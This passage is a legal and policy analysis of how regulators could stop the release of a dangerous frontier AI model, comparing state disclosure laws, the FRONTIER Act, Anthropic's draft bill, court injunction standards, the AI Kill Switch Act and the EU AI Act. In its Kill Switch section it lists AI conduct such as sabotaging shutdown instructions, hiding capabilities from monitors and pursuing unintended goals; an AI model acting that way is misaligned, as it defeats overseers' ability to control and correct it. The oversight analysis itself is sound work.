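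Section 5 would apply to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, unlike an auditor, who checks compliance. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The evaluator would report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months, and recommend corrections.

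The company would have 14 days to explain what it had done or would do in response. It could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an evaluator, give it access or file the required responses. Section 5 does not expressly penalise a company for rejecting the evaluator's advice. The bill requires the department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create a duty to follow that advice, but the phrase could also refer to corrections by the evaluators themselves.

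| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Outside audit | Maximum penalty for disclosure violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin in 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly | $1 million, then $3 million |
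| FRONTIER Act, sections 4 and 5 | Bill | 72 hours | Yearly audit; for very large developers, also an assessment at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

A federal law might override the state laws. In June, the two House members behind the FRONTIER Act released a broader discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development, including these three, for three years.

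### Could a missing report hold up a release?

The FRONTIER Act's disclosure requirement could be used to delay a release. Section 4 requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a model. The Attorney General could ask for an injunction "ensuring compliance" with that section, and a judge could order the developer not to release the model until it publishes the report.

The developer could end this kind of order by publishing the report, even if its contents were alarming, whereas to end an injunction based on the model's danger, it would have to fix the problem or persuade the judge that the risk was tolerable.

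The disclosure laws in California and New York allow penalties for missing reports, but don't provide for injunctions. An attorney general could try to seek an injunction under older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against unlawful business practices, and a New York statute allows them against repeated or persistent illegality, though one missing report might not qualify. A developer might also argue that forcing it to publish violates its right to free speech.

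The duty to follow a framework could give the government more leverage. Suppose a developer's framework promises not to release any model that gives useful help with biological weapons until an outside evaluator has approved its safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could ask a judge to enforce that promise, and the judge's order would stop the release on safety grounds.

But the developer could first rewrite the promise in its framework. Under the federal bill, as under the state laws, it would then have 30 days to publish a justification. The Commerce Department could make this harder by requiring every framework to include a firm limit on releases. The bill mostly lists subjects a framework must cover, so it does not clearly authorise such a requirement, and developers would surely argue that the department had exceeded its powers.

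### Model X under these schemes

Under the California and New York laws, the evaluator's finding on day 0 would not be a critical safety incident, since nobody has been hurt, no weights have been stolen and the model has not escaped control. The developer would not have to publish anything about it until day 30, so state officials might learn of it only when the public did, unless an employee warned them. The day 30 report would have to include the evaluator's result if the evaluation was part of the developer's framework. Otherwise, the developer might try to publish only its own 0.1 percent estimate, at the risk of a lawsuit for misleading the public. If it reported everything honestly, it could still release Model X on schedule.

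New York's original bill would have given the attorney general grounds to sue before day 30. The state would have had to show an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, and a judge would have had to decide whether the evaluator's estimate was enough evidence of that risk.

The June order would help even less, because its tests are for cyber capabilities and Model X's danger is biological. The developer could also decline to take part.

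The FRONTIER Act would give the government the information much sooner. Assume that Model X's developer is very large and that the evaluator had previously found its safeguards adequate. The evaluator's new report would reach the Commerce Department on day 0. The developer would have to respond to the evaluator by day 7, and the evaluator would have another week to say whether the response was good enough. By day 21 the department would have both the response and that opinion. Sections 4 and 5 would still let the developer release the model on day 30. But if the evaluator judged the risk imminent, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, for a possible emergency order under section 8.

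### Evidence without a decision

That referral is the best argument for including disclosure in a blocking regime. A government that must justify a block needs evidence, and the company holds most of it. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could obtain the evaluator's unredacted report and order another assessment to check its findings. This would help the government defend a justified order in court and would also expose a weak one. Disclosure can also have some effect without an order, because customers, investors and the company's own directors may object to a risky launch once they know about it.

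The objection is that disclosure leaves the decision with the developer, which profits from the release, writes the framework and sets its thresholds. The California and New York legislatures acknowledged the limits of this approach in their findings, which state that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. The forum post makes a similar complaint about the FRONTIER Act, that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. A developer whose evaluator found serious but not imminent dangers could acknowledge them all and carry on.

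The objection is strongest for open-weight models. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all let a developer publish its transparency report at release. If the developer released the weights at the same time, people could already have downloaded them by the time officials read the report. A legislature could require the report several weeks before release, much as the June order invites developers to provide early access to the model. Officials would then have time to go to court, but they would still need a law that allowed a judge to stop the release.

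## How would a regulator get a court injunction against a release?

The bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 relies on court injunctions. Anthropic would itself be bound by the law, and it had a recent grievance because in June it lost two products to an order that no judge had reviewed first. In November the bill was still an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

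### The steps in Anthropic's draft

Independent evaluators would periodically assess each developer and its frontier models, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of the end of the assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator who saw alarming results early in a long assessment might therefore not have to report them for weeks.

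If Commerce agreed with the evaluator, it could ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Other federal bodies would be barred from acting, and Business Today reports that the bar would also cover a model's development and internal use. This would protect a developer from agencies that might want to punish it. But if Commerce declined to sue, whether for good reasons or because the company had friends in the administration, no other federal official could sue, and a judge cannot open a case herself.

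Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. If the draft had been law in June and a court had treated the export-control order against Anthropic's models as a suspension, Commerce would first have had to convince a judge that mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage were imminent. It would probably have failed on the evidence that officials made public. However, Congress would be replacing a fast power that a court might strike down with a slower one that has a firmer legal basis.

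The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's June framework, although a company spokesperson said that it represents the framework's proposals, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. In June, Anthropic suggested four grounds on which an agency could act:

- The developer has not completed and published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
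- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- An assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already released. None of these grounds requires the danger to be imminent. For example, the agency could go to court over a rushed evaluation without proving anything about the model itself.

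Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, also described the aim more broadly than the draft does. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that Commerce, backed by an evaluator's assessment, should be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". A model could fit that description without posing an imminent risk.

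After safety advocates objected strongly to the draft, Anthropic said it would revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino promised to change the parts that override state law, so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. CNA quotes him calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, under which Commerce could issue an order before going to court.

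Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Their September draft included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The news outlet Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan deal on hold, partly because the company objected to giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power" (relayed in Newsquawk, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*). The report relies on unnamed sources and does not explain the phrase. Anthropic may have opposed the power altogether, or only a broader version than the one in its own draft.

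### What the government would have to prove

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The model would also have to "materially contribute" to the harm, so Commerce would probably lose if the model only provided information found in a textbook.

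In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, approves of a numerical threshold because vague criteria would let officials punish companies they dislike. It also argues that the government should have to prove its case to a judge, with expedited review when the danger is urgent. The draft's figures for deaths and damage are clear, but the definition that Cato quotes sets no minimum probability, so many cases would depend on the word "imminent", which is much less clear.

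In a civil case, the government ordinarily has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Here it would have to show that a risk exists, not that an attack will happen. A judge could therefore be quite sure that a model creates a 2 percent chance of a mass-casualty attack within a year and still have to decide whether that risk is imminent.

In everyday speech, a risk that would take months to materialize probably isn't "imminent". The government has a better argument from environmental law. The main federal law on hazardous waste allows lawsuits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted that under this wording the threat must exist now, although its effects may come later. Commerce could similarly argue that Model X would become an imminent danger once the public had access to it, even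 if an attack would take months to prepare. But the word "may" makes the waste law's test easier to meet than a requirement that a model "poses" an imminent risk. Congress could avoid the dispute by defining "imminent", but Commerce would still need evidence that test results can show imminence in that sense.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

A full trial could take months, so Commerce would ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the release in the meantime. Unless Congress provided otherwise, Commerce would have to meet the four-part test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). It would have to show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships is in its favour, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

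In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts granted an injunction, holding that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough. The Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely and lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged. It also gave great weight to senior officers' view that these restrictions would make the training less effective.

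Commerce would have serious difficulty showing that releasing Model X is likely to cause irreparable harm. Deaths are irreparable, but a 2 percent chance of an attack doesn't make one likely. If the developer planned to publish the weights, Commerce could argue instead that publication is certain to cause a permanent loss of control over them. A judge might accept this, or might respond that losing control does no harm unless someone misuses the model. Commerce couldn't make this argument against a hosted service, because the developer would keep the weights.

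The other factors are easier for Commerce. With a short delay, the developer would lose some sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor, and its customers would wait longer for a better product. The judge would weigh these harms against a small chance of many deaths. Commerce could also cite the deference the Navy received, although a judge might trust admirals on naval training more than she trusts Commerce officials on biological weapons.

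Some courts used to apply an easier test when a federal agency asked for the injunction. The Supreme Court rejected this for one agency in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024). Starbucks had fired seven workers in Memphis who were trying to form a union, and the National Labor Relations Board wanted them back at work while it heard their case. The lower courts asked only whether the Board had "reasonable cause" to believe that Starbucks had broken the law, and whether an injunction was "just and proper". The Supreme Court held that the Board had to pass the same four-part test as anyone else, because Congress had not clearly displaced that test by authorising courts to grant relief they found "just and proper".

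A law providing only that a judge "may" suspend a model at Commerce's request would therefore almost certainly leave the *Winter* test in place. But Congress can change the test if it does so clearly. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, judges weigh the equities and the Commission's likelihood of success, and courts have long read the Act as not requiring proof of irreparable harm. Congress can also settle the balance of hardships in advance. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to save an endangered fish because Congress had already decided that endangered species took priority.

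Congress could tell judges to presume irreparable harm once an evaluator has found a qualifying risk, or to grant the injunction if Commerce shows a substantial chance of winning at trial. Either rule would help Commerce against Model X, but a mistaken evaluation would then do the developer more harm. Congress would still need to set a minimum probability to settle whether a 2 percent risk is large enough to justify a block.

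### Emergency orders, secret evidence and appeals

Both sides would need time to prepare for a hearing on a preliminary injunction. If the release was close, Commerce could first ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within hours. Courts apply essentially the same four factors as for a preliminary injunction. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to issue the order without notice to the other side, but only if a sworn statement gives specific facts showing that irreparable injury would occur before the other side could be heard. The government's lawyer must also explain why the court should not require notice.

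A regulator would have a good reason to seek an order without notifying the developer if the release were open-weight, because a developer that learned of the lawsuit could upload the weights before the hearing. The reason is much weaker for a hosted service, since a later order could still cut off access. A developer that received an order issued without notice could ask the judge to dissolve it after giving the regulator two days' notice.

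Private parties who win these orders normally have to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Rule 65 exempts the federal government, so a developer that lost a month of sales to a mistaken order would have no bond to recover its losses from.

The order would bind the developer, its employees, and anyone who knew of the order and worked with them to evade it. A hosting platform could not knowingly help the developer publish the weights. But the order would not ordinarily bind people unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights.

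Some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. The report on Model X might include the prompts that defeat its safeguards, or the model's instructions for making a weapon. A judge can seal such material and limit access to the parties' lawyers and experts. This is reasonably fair to the developer, because its lawyers and experts can still see the evidence and answer it.

Classified evidence is harder to handle. Suppose Commerce's case depended on intelligence that a terrorist group was looking for a model like this one. Commerce might want to show the intelligence only to the judge, but then the developer couldn't rebut it. Congress has expressly allowed secret evidence in some cases, such as challenges to the government's list of foreign terrorist organisations. In other cases, judges have been wary of it. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese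 owner to sell the app or see it banned, but declined to consider the classified evidence the government had submitted. A law on AI models could let lawyers with security clearances see the evidence on the developer's behalf, or require the government to give the developer an unclassified summary.

Either side could immediately appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction to the federal appeals court in Washington. Temporary restraining orders usually cannot be appealed. An injunction ordinarily stays in force during the appeal unless a court suspends it, so a developer that lost would have to keep waiting to release its model. If the judge refused the injunction, a developer that planned to publish the model's weights could lawfully upload them at once, and the appeals court might have only minutes to intervene. Congress could give the government time to appeal by extending any temporary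 order for a few days after a refusal.

### Advance notice and the example of merger control

Officials can't ask a court to stop a release unless they know about it in time. Anthropic's framework would require a developer to publish test results and other safety information when it makes a model generally available, which is too late to block the release. Evaluators might warn Commerce earlier, but the draft calls for periodic evaluations, and if these took place every six months, a developer could finish training a model after one evaluation and release it before the next.

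American merger law deals with the same problem. Before 1976, companies could often complete a merger before antitrust officials had time to challenge it. El Paso Natural Gas acquired a competitor in 1957. The Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up the business in 1964, but the company did not finish doing so until 1974. In the meantime, customers lost whatever benefit competition between the two companies would have brought.

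The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. Officials can ask for more information through a "second request", which normally extends the wait until 30 days after both companies comply. The companies may then complete the merger unless an agency persuades a judge to stop them. They face daily fines if they complete it early, even if the merger would do no harm.

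A similar law for AI models could require a developer to send Commerce the evaluator's report and a planned release date, then wait 30 days. Commerce could extend the wait by asking for more tests. If the developer released the model on day 20, the government would only have to prove the release date and would not need to show that the model was dangerous. If Commerce did nothing, the developer could release the model when the wait ended, so the law would not require pre-approval.

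The comparison with merger cases has limits. Merger cases are slow, and companies often agree to delay a deal until the judge rules. The Federal Trade Commission sued in February 2024 to stop the supermarket chain Kroger from buying its competitor Albertsons, and won a preliminary injunction that December. A developer that had to wait that long could win in court and still lose most of its model's commercial value, because competitors might release better models in the meantime. Judges in merger cases can also rely on decades of precedent. For example, they presume that a merger is unlawful if it would leave one company with a very large market share, unless the companies show otherwise. Judges have no comparable body of law to help them decide what to infer from a model's score on a test of biological knowledge.

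State attorneys general and private parties can also sue to stop a merger, and a Washington State judge blocked the Kroger deal on the same day as the federal judge. In Anthropic's draft, only Commerce could ask for a suspension. But if several enforcers could sue, a developer might have to defend the same release several times.

### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have let the state attorney general seek an injunction. It initially covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

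Anthropic objected to an earlier version of the bill because officials could have penalised developers before any harm occurred. In August 2024 Wiener amended it so that the main civil penalties would apply only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still have sought an injunction without showing harm or an imminent threat. His case would therefore have been easier to make than Commerce's would be under Anthropic's 2026 draft, because he could have relied on an unreasonable risk that was not imminent.

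SB 1047 did not solve the timing problem, however. The developer would have had up to 30 days after releasing a model to send the attorney general a statement of compliance. The attorney general would have received the company's general safety protocol earlier, but that might not have included a particular model's release date or final test results.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by whether they were used in high-risk settings, and said it could give the public a false sense of security. CSIS notes that the strictest state proposals have generally failed, while milder ones closer to existing industry practice have become law.

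### Model X in court

Suppose Congress has passed a law like Anthropic's draft, with no waiting period. On day 0, the evaluator finishes assessing Model X and concludes that the risk is imminent. Commerce then takes two weeks to check the finding and prepare a lawsuit. The developer plans to release the model on day 30, but the law doesn't require it to keep to that date.

| Day | What happens | Could the developer lawfully release Model X? |
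|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator completes its assessment | Yes |
| 3 | The deadline for reporting to Commerce | Yes |
| 3 to 17 | Commerce checks the finding and prepares its case | Yes |
| 17 | Commerce sues and asks for a temporary restraining order | Yes, until the judge issues the order |
| 18 | The judge grants a 14-day order | No |
| 30 | The planned release date | No |
| 32 | The order expires, unless the judge extends it | Yes, if the judge has refused a preliminary injunction or has not yet ruled |

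On this schedule, Commerce would stop the planned release with 12 days to spare. But for more than two weeks beforehand, the developer could lawfully have released the model at any time. If Commerce had needed four weeks to prepare instead of two, it would have sued on day 31, the day after the launch.

A developer that thought the evaluator was wrong would be tempted to release early, because it would know about the finding by day 0 or soon afterwards and could expect a lawsuit. Launching a hosted service early would gain it little, since a judge could still suspend the service and might be less sympathetic to a company that had rushed to release before the court could act. But if the developer published the weights on day 5, Commerce would have no way to recall them, even if it won every later hearing.

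A 30-day waiting period starting on day 0 would make release unlawful until day 30, and a request for more information would extend the period. This would give Commerce time to prepare its case. But Commerce would still have to convince the judge that a 2 percent chance of an attack within a year was an imminent risk and, unless Congress had relaxed the *Winter* test, that irreparable harm was likely.

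## How would an agency order work, with courts reviewing it afterwards?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would remove the period in which the developer could lawfully release Model X before a judge stepped in, because an order from the Secretary of Commerce would bind the developer as soon as it arrived. Every order would have an expiry date, but a developer with no constitutional claim might have to wait 45 days before any judge had the power to review one.

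### What the Secretary would have to find

The U.S. House of Representatives bill allows an order when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk only has to be a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A risk that exists today is therefore "present", even if any attack would come months from now. On this reading, Commerce would only have to argue that a 2 percent chance of an attack within a year is material. Under Anthropic's draft, it would have to argue that the risk is imminent, and could lose on that point.

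A developer would answer that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. Evaluators must refer a model to the Secretary only if the risk is imminent, and that limit would make little sense if every catastrophic risk qualified. A court might well agree and look for some urgency, but the definition gives the government the stronger initial argument.

The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons. If the department had published methods for assessing such risks, officials would first have to apply them to the model and attach the result. Otherwise, no technical assessment would be required. The Secretary would also have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but could act over that official's objection.

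The bill therefore leaves the decision to one political appointee. In their account of the dispute over chip exports, Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions. An inquiry does not establish wrongdoing, but it shows why a developer might want a second person to approve an order.

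Section 8 covers any company that has trained or started training a frontier model, whatever its revenue, so a start-up too small for the bill's audit rules could still receive an emergency order.

### From provisional order to final order

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination, not a technical assessment. Before issuing it, he would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so a day or two might be enough.

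The Secretary could skip the notice if the risk is too imminent to allow time for it, and would have to explain this in writing when he serves the order. As with a court order issued without notice, this exception matters most when a developer is about to publish weights. The Secretary would struggle to claim that he had no time to warn a company whose hosted service was due to launch in three weeks.

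Each order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, set out the restrictions and a timetable for compliance, and state what would lead the Secretary to lift it. If the developer could take a corrective step to remove the danger, the order must describe it. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic contained no such criteria.

The developer would have 10 days from service to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary could appoint the hearing officer himself. The developer would see all the information the Secretary relied on. There is no stated exception for classified material, which might discourage the Secretary from relying on intelligence.

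The bill doesn't define the "adequate evidence" that the Secretary would have to show at the hearing. Federal contracting rules use the same term for the evidence officials need to suspend a company suspected of misconduct, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, a careful report by a licensed evaluator would probably be enough against Model X, even if the developer's experts disagreed.

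A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must decide any request for a hearing and then issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. If he misses the deadline for a decision and the 45 days run out, the order lapses. He cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

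A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A developer that has fixed its model does not have to wait for any of these dates. It can apply to the Secretary to lift the order, and he must answer within 14 days. He must lift the order if the developer has met the stated criteria or if the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. This would often be quicker than winning in court for a company that can train a better filter in about two weeks, as Anthropic did in June, but it would not help a company that thinks its model was safe all along.

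The Secretary would have to publish final orders, redacted where necessary, but not provisional ones. He would have to send both kinds to four congressional committees within three days.

### How long Model X could wait for a judge

Suppose the evaluator decides on day 0 that Model X's risk is imminent and refers the case to the Secretary on day 3. The department notifies the developer on day 10, considers its reply, and serves a provisional order on day 17. The developer loses its right to release the model that day, whereas in the court example Commerce had only filed its lawsuit by then.

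| Event | If the developer requests a hearing on day 17 | If it requests one on day 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order takes effect | Day 17 | Day 17 |
| Developer's planned release date | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Last day for the hearing decision | Day 47 | Day 57 |
| Provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it | Day 54 | Day 62 |
| Final order issued at the last moment lapses unless renewed | Day 144 | Day 152 |

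The courts could not review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer that asked for a hearing immediately could limit the wait to 37 days. One that took the full 10 days to ask, or did not ask at all, might wait 45. The Secretary could shorten the wait by deciding early, but the bill gives him no reason to.

If the official never issued a final order, the courts could never review the provisional one. He could stop Model X on day 17, let the order lapse on day 62, and leave the developer with a month of lost sales and no ruling on whether he had acted lawfully. An official who wanted to punish a company, or who had weak evidence, might find this the safest way to use the power. Congress could fix this by letting courts review an order that has lapsed, or review a provisional order after, say, 14 days.

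The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. A developer could bring such a claim on day 17, and might cite the postponement of review as one of its grounds. It is less clear from the wording whether the exception covers a developer that accepts the law as valid but claims that this particular order violates its rights.

Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible, but it has no deadline for ruling. If the ruling took two months, a developer that sued on day 62 would get it around day 122, three months after its planned release.

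The developer would also have trouble getting the order suspended while the case is pending. Judges can usually suspend an agency's order early in a case if the company will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm while it waits. Under section 8, the judge may suspend a final order only if she determines that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, which is the same finding she would need to strike it down. If section 8 is read literally, the developer would have to win the case before it could get temporary relief.

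### Enforcing an order without proof of irreparable harm

If the developer released Model X anyway, the Attorney General could ask the same court to enforce the order. Normally the judge would decide whether the developer had broken the law, and then whether an injunction was the right response, taking irreparable harm into account. But Congress can decide in advance whether a violation requires an injunction, if it does so clearly.

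Section 8 is clear that the court "shall" require compliance if the government shows that someone has violated an order or is about to. The government would not have to show irreparable harm. The judge would check that the order exists and that the developer is breaking it, but could not re-examine whether a final order was valid.

Without this rule, an emergency order would be much weaker. The government would have to prove Model X's danger to a judge before it could make the developer obey, and every enforcement case would become the trial that the bill tries to postpone. The disadvantage is that a developer that receives a mistaken order must comply, wait for a final order and then sue. If it releases the model instead, it cannot defend itself by proving that the model is safe.

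The bill's maximum fine for a single violation is $10 million a day, so a developer that defied a provisional order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million. The largest developers could pay that, but their executives might worry more about the criminal penalty. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison.

### Modified models, derived models and other people's copies

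Section 8 extends an order to any version made by changing the original model's weights, to stop a developer from escaping the order by altering the model slightly and renaming it. These changes include retraining the model on new data, storing its weights at lower precision, removing some of them, or merging them with another model's.

An order would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This is meant to stop a developer from distilling Model X into a successor with the same dangerous knowledge. But developers routinely use one model's answers to train the next. If a developer had used Model X to write millions of math practice problems for its successor, the order could cover the successor too, even if it contained no useful knowledge about pathogens. The Secretary could exclude such models when he drafts the order. If he didn't, it would be up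 to the developer to ask him to lift the order in part.

Like an injunction, the order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them break it, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights. That person's retrained copy might count as a modified model, but they would have no duty to obey the order.

### The exclusive route

Section 8 would also prevent any federal official, including the President, from using any other power to restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any such action would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once to stop it.

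The clause responds to the kind of problem Anthropic had in June, but it might not have prevented it. Lutnick's letter relied on the danger that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the models. He could argue that this danger is a different ground from catastrophic risk, so export law still applied. Anthropic could reply that officials were really worried about cyberattacks, which the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes. Since the clause covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" on the forbidden ground, the court would have to determine the officials' actual reasons, and officials would learn to keep that ground out of their letters.

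The government's broad reading of "imminent" would also limit its own options, because officials cannot use any other law to address risks that section 8 covers. If the Commerce Department argued for a wide definition in one case, it could later be unable to use export controls against a model that posed only a slow-moving danger.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

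The bill would first require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off all users, or suspend particular accounts. Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The department would have to take into account that a sudden shutdown could disrupt power, water or other essential services that rely on the model.

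The Secretary could order any of the shutdown actions, in proportion to the danger, but only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
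- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Incidents in structured testing don't count. The first, third and fourth kinds require no injury or damage, so a fairly minor episode might technically allow an order, although the response would have to be proportionate. But the Secretary could not act on a prediction of harm. Model X has not misbehaved. It is dangerous because a person might use it to do harm, and its evaluator discovered this in a test. Homeland Security could probably act only after an attack had killed 10 people, and even then the developer could dispute whether helping the attacker was unintended conduct by the model.

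The bill's coverage is narrower than section 8's in other ways. It applies to systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, and only if the company earns at least $500 million a year from the technology and offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only publishes weights would probably not be covered. The bill also exempts systems that a company operates or makes available only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Homeland Security could revise these definitions by regulation every year, taking into account how developers make weights available, so it might try to cover open-weight developers.

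A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. He must answer within five days, and if he does not, the request fails automatically. The order stays in force throughout. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order. The bill does not make the company wait for reconsideration first, although federal courts usually decline to hear a company whose request is still pending. Even if it had to wait, it could go to court within about a week of the order.

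That is much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, and the appeals court could use the ordinary test for suspending an order. But the bill gives the company no hearing before a shutdown, and it sets no expiry date for an order or conditions for ending it. A company that lost in court could remain shut down until the Secretary decided to lift the order. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

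### The power that the EU already has

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already restrict AI models. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's documents do not show whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale danger that comes from the most capable models. The Act's preamble gives help with weapons development as an example. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Commission can use outside experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. A panel of independent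 scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

Article 93 lets the Commission act on its findings by asking a developer to comply with its duties, to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The power to ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall has no specific trigger, only a general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. EU law also requires official measures to go no further than necessary, so the Commission would probably have to explain why better safeguards would not be enough.

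The Act calls these measures "requests", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. The Commission must usually give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent.

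A developer can challenge a binding measure before the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It doesn't have to wait for a second, final decision, as it would under section 8. A "request" is probably binding enough to challenge because it carries the threat of a fine, though this is open to argument. The measure stays in force unless the court suspends it, and to get a suspension the company must show serious and irreparable harm. EU judges rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable. When ByteDance, TikTok's owner, challenged its designation under the EU's digital competition law in November 2023, the court's president refused to suspend the decision. The court ruled against the company the following July, after eight months, even though the case was fast-tracked.

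The courts also tend to defer to the Commission on complex technical questions, though they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Article 93 has no equivalent of the 45-day and 90-day limits, so a restriction could last indefinitely.

The Commission appears not to have restricted or withdrawn any model in its first four months with the power. It may already have used its milder powers, such as requesting information from a developer or holding talks with one, because it can do so without publicity.

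The Commission would probably know about Model X before day 30, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It might not know about the evaluator's finding. If it did, it could give the developer 10 working days to respond and still act before the planned release, but only for the EU market, so the developer could go ahead in the United States. If the developer published the weights there, Europeans could download them the same day.

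### Workplaces and mines

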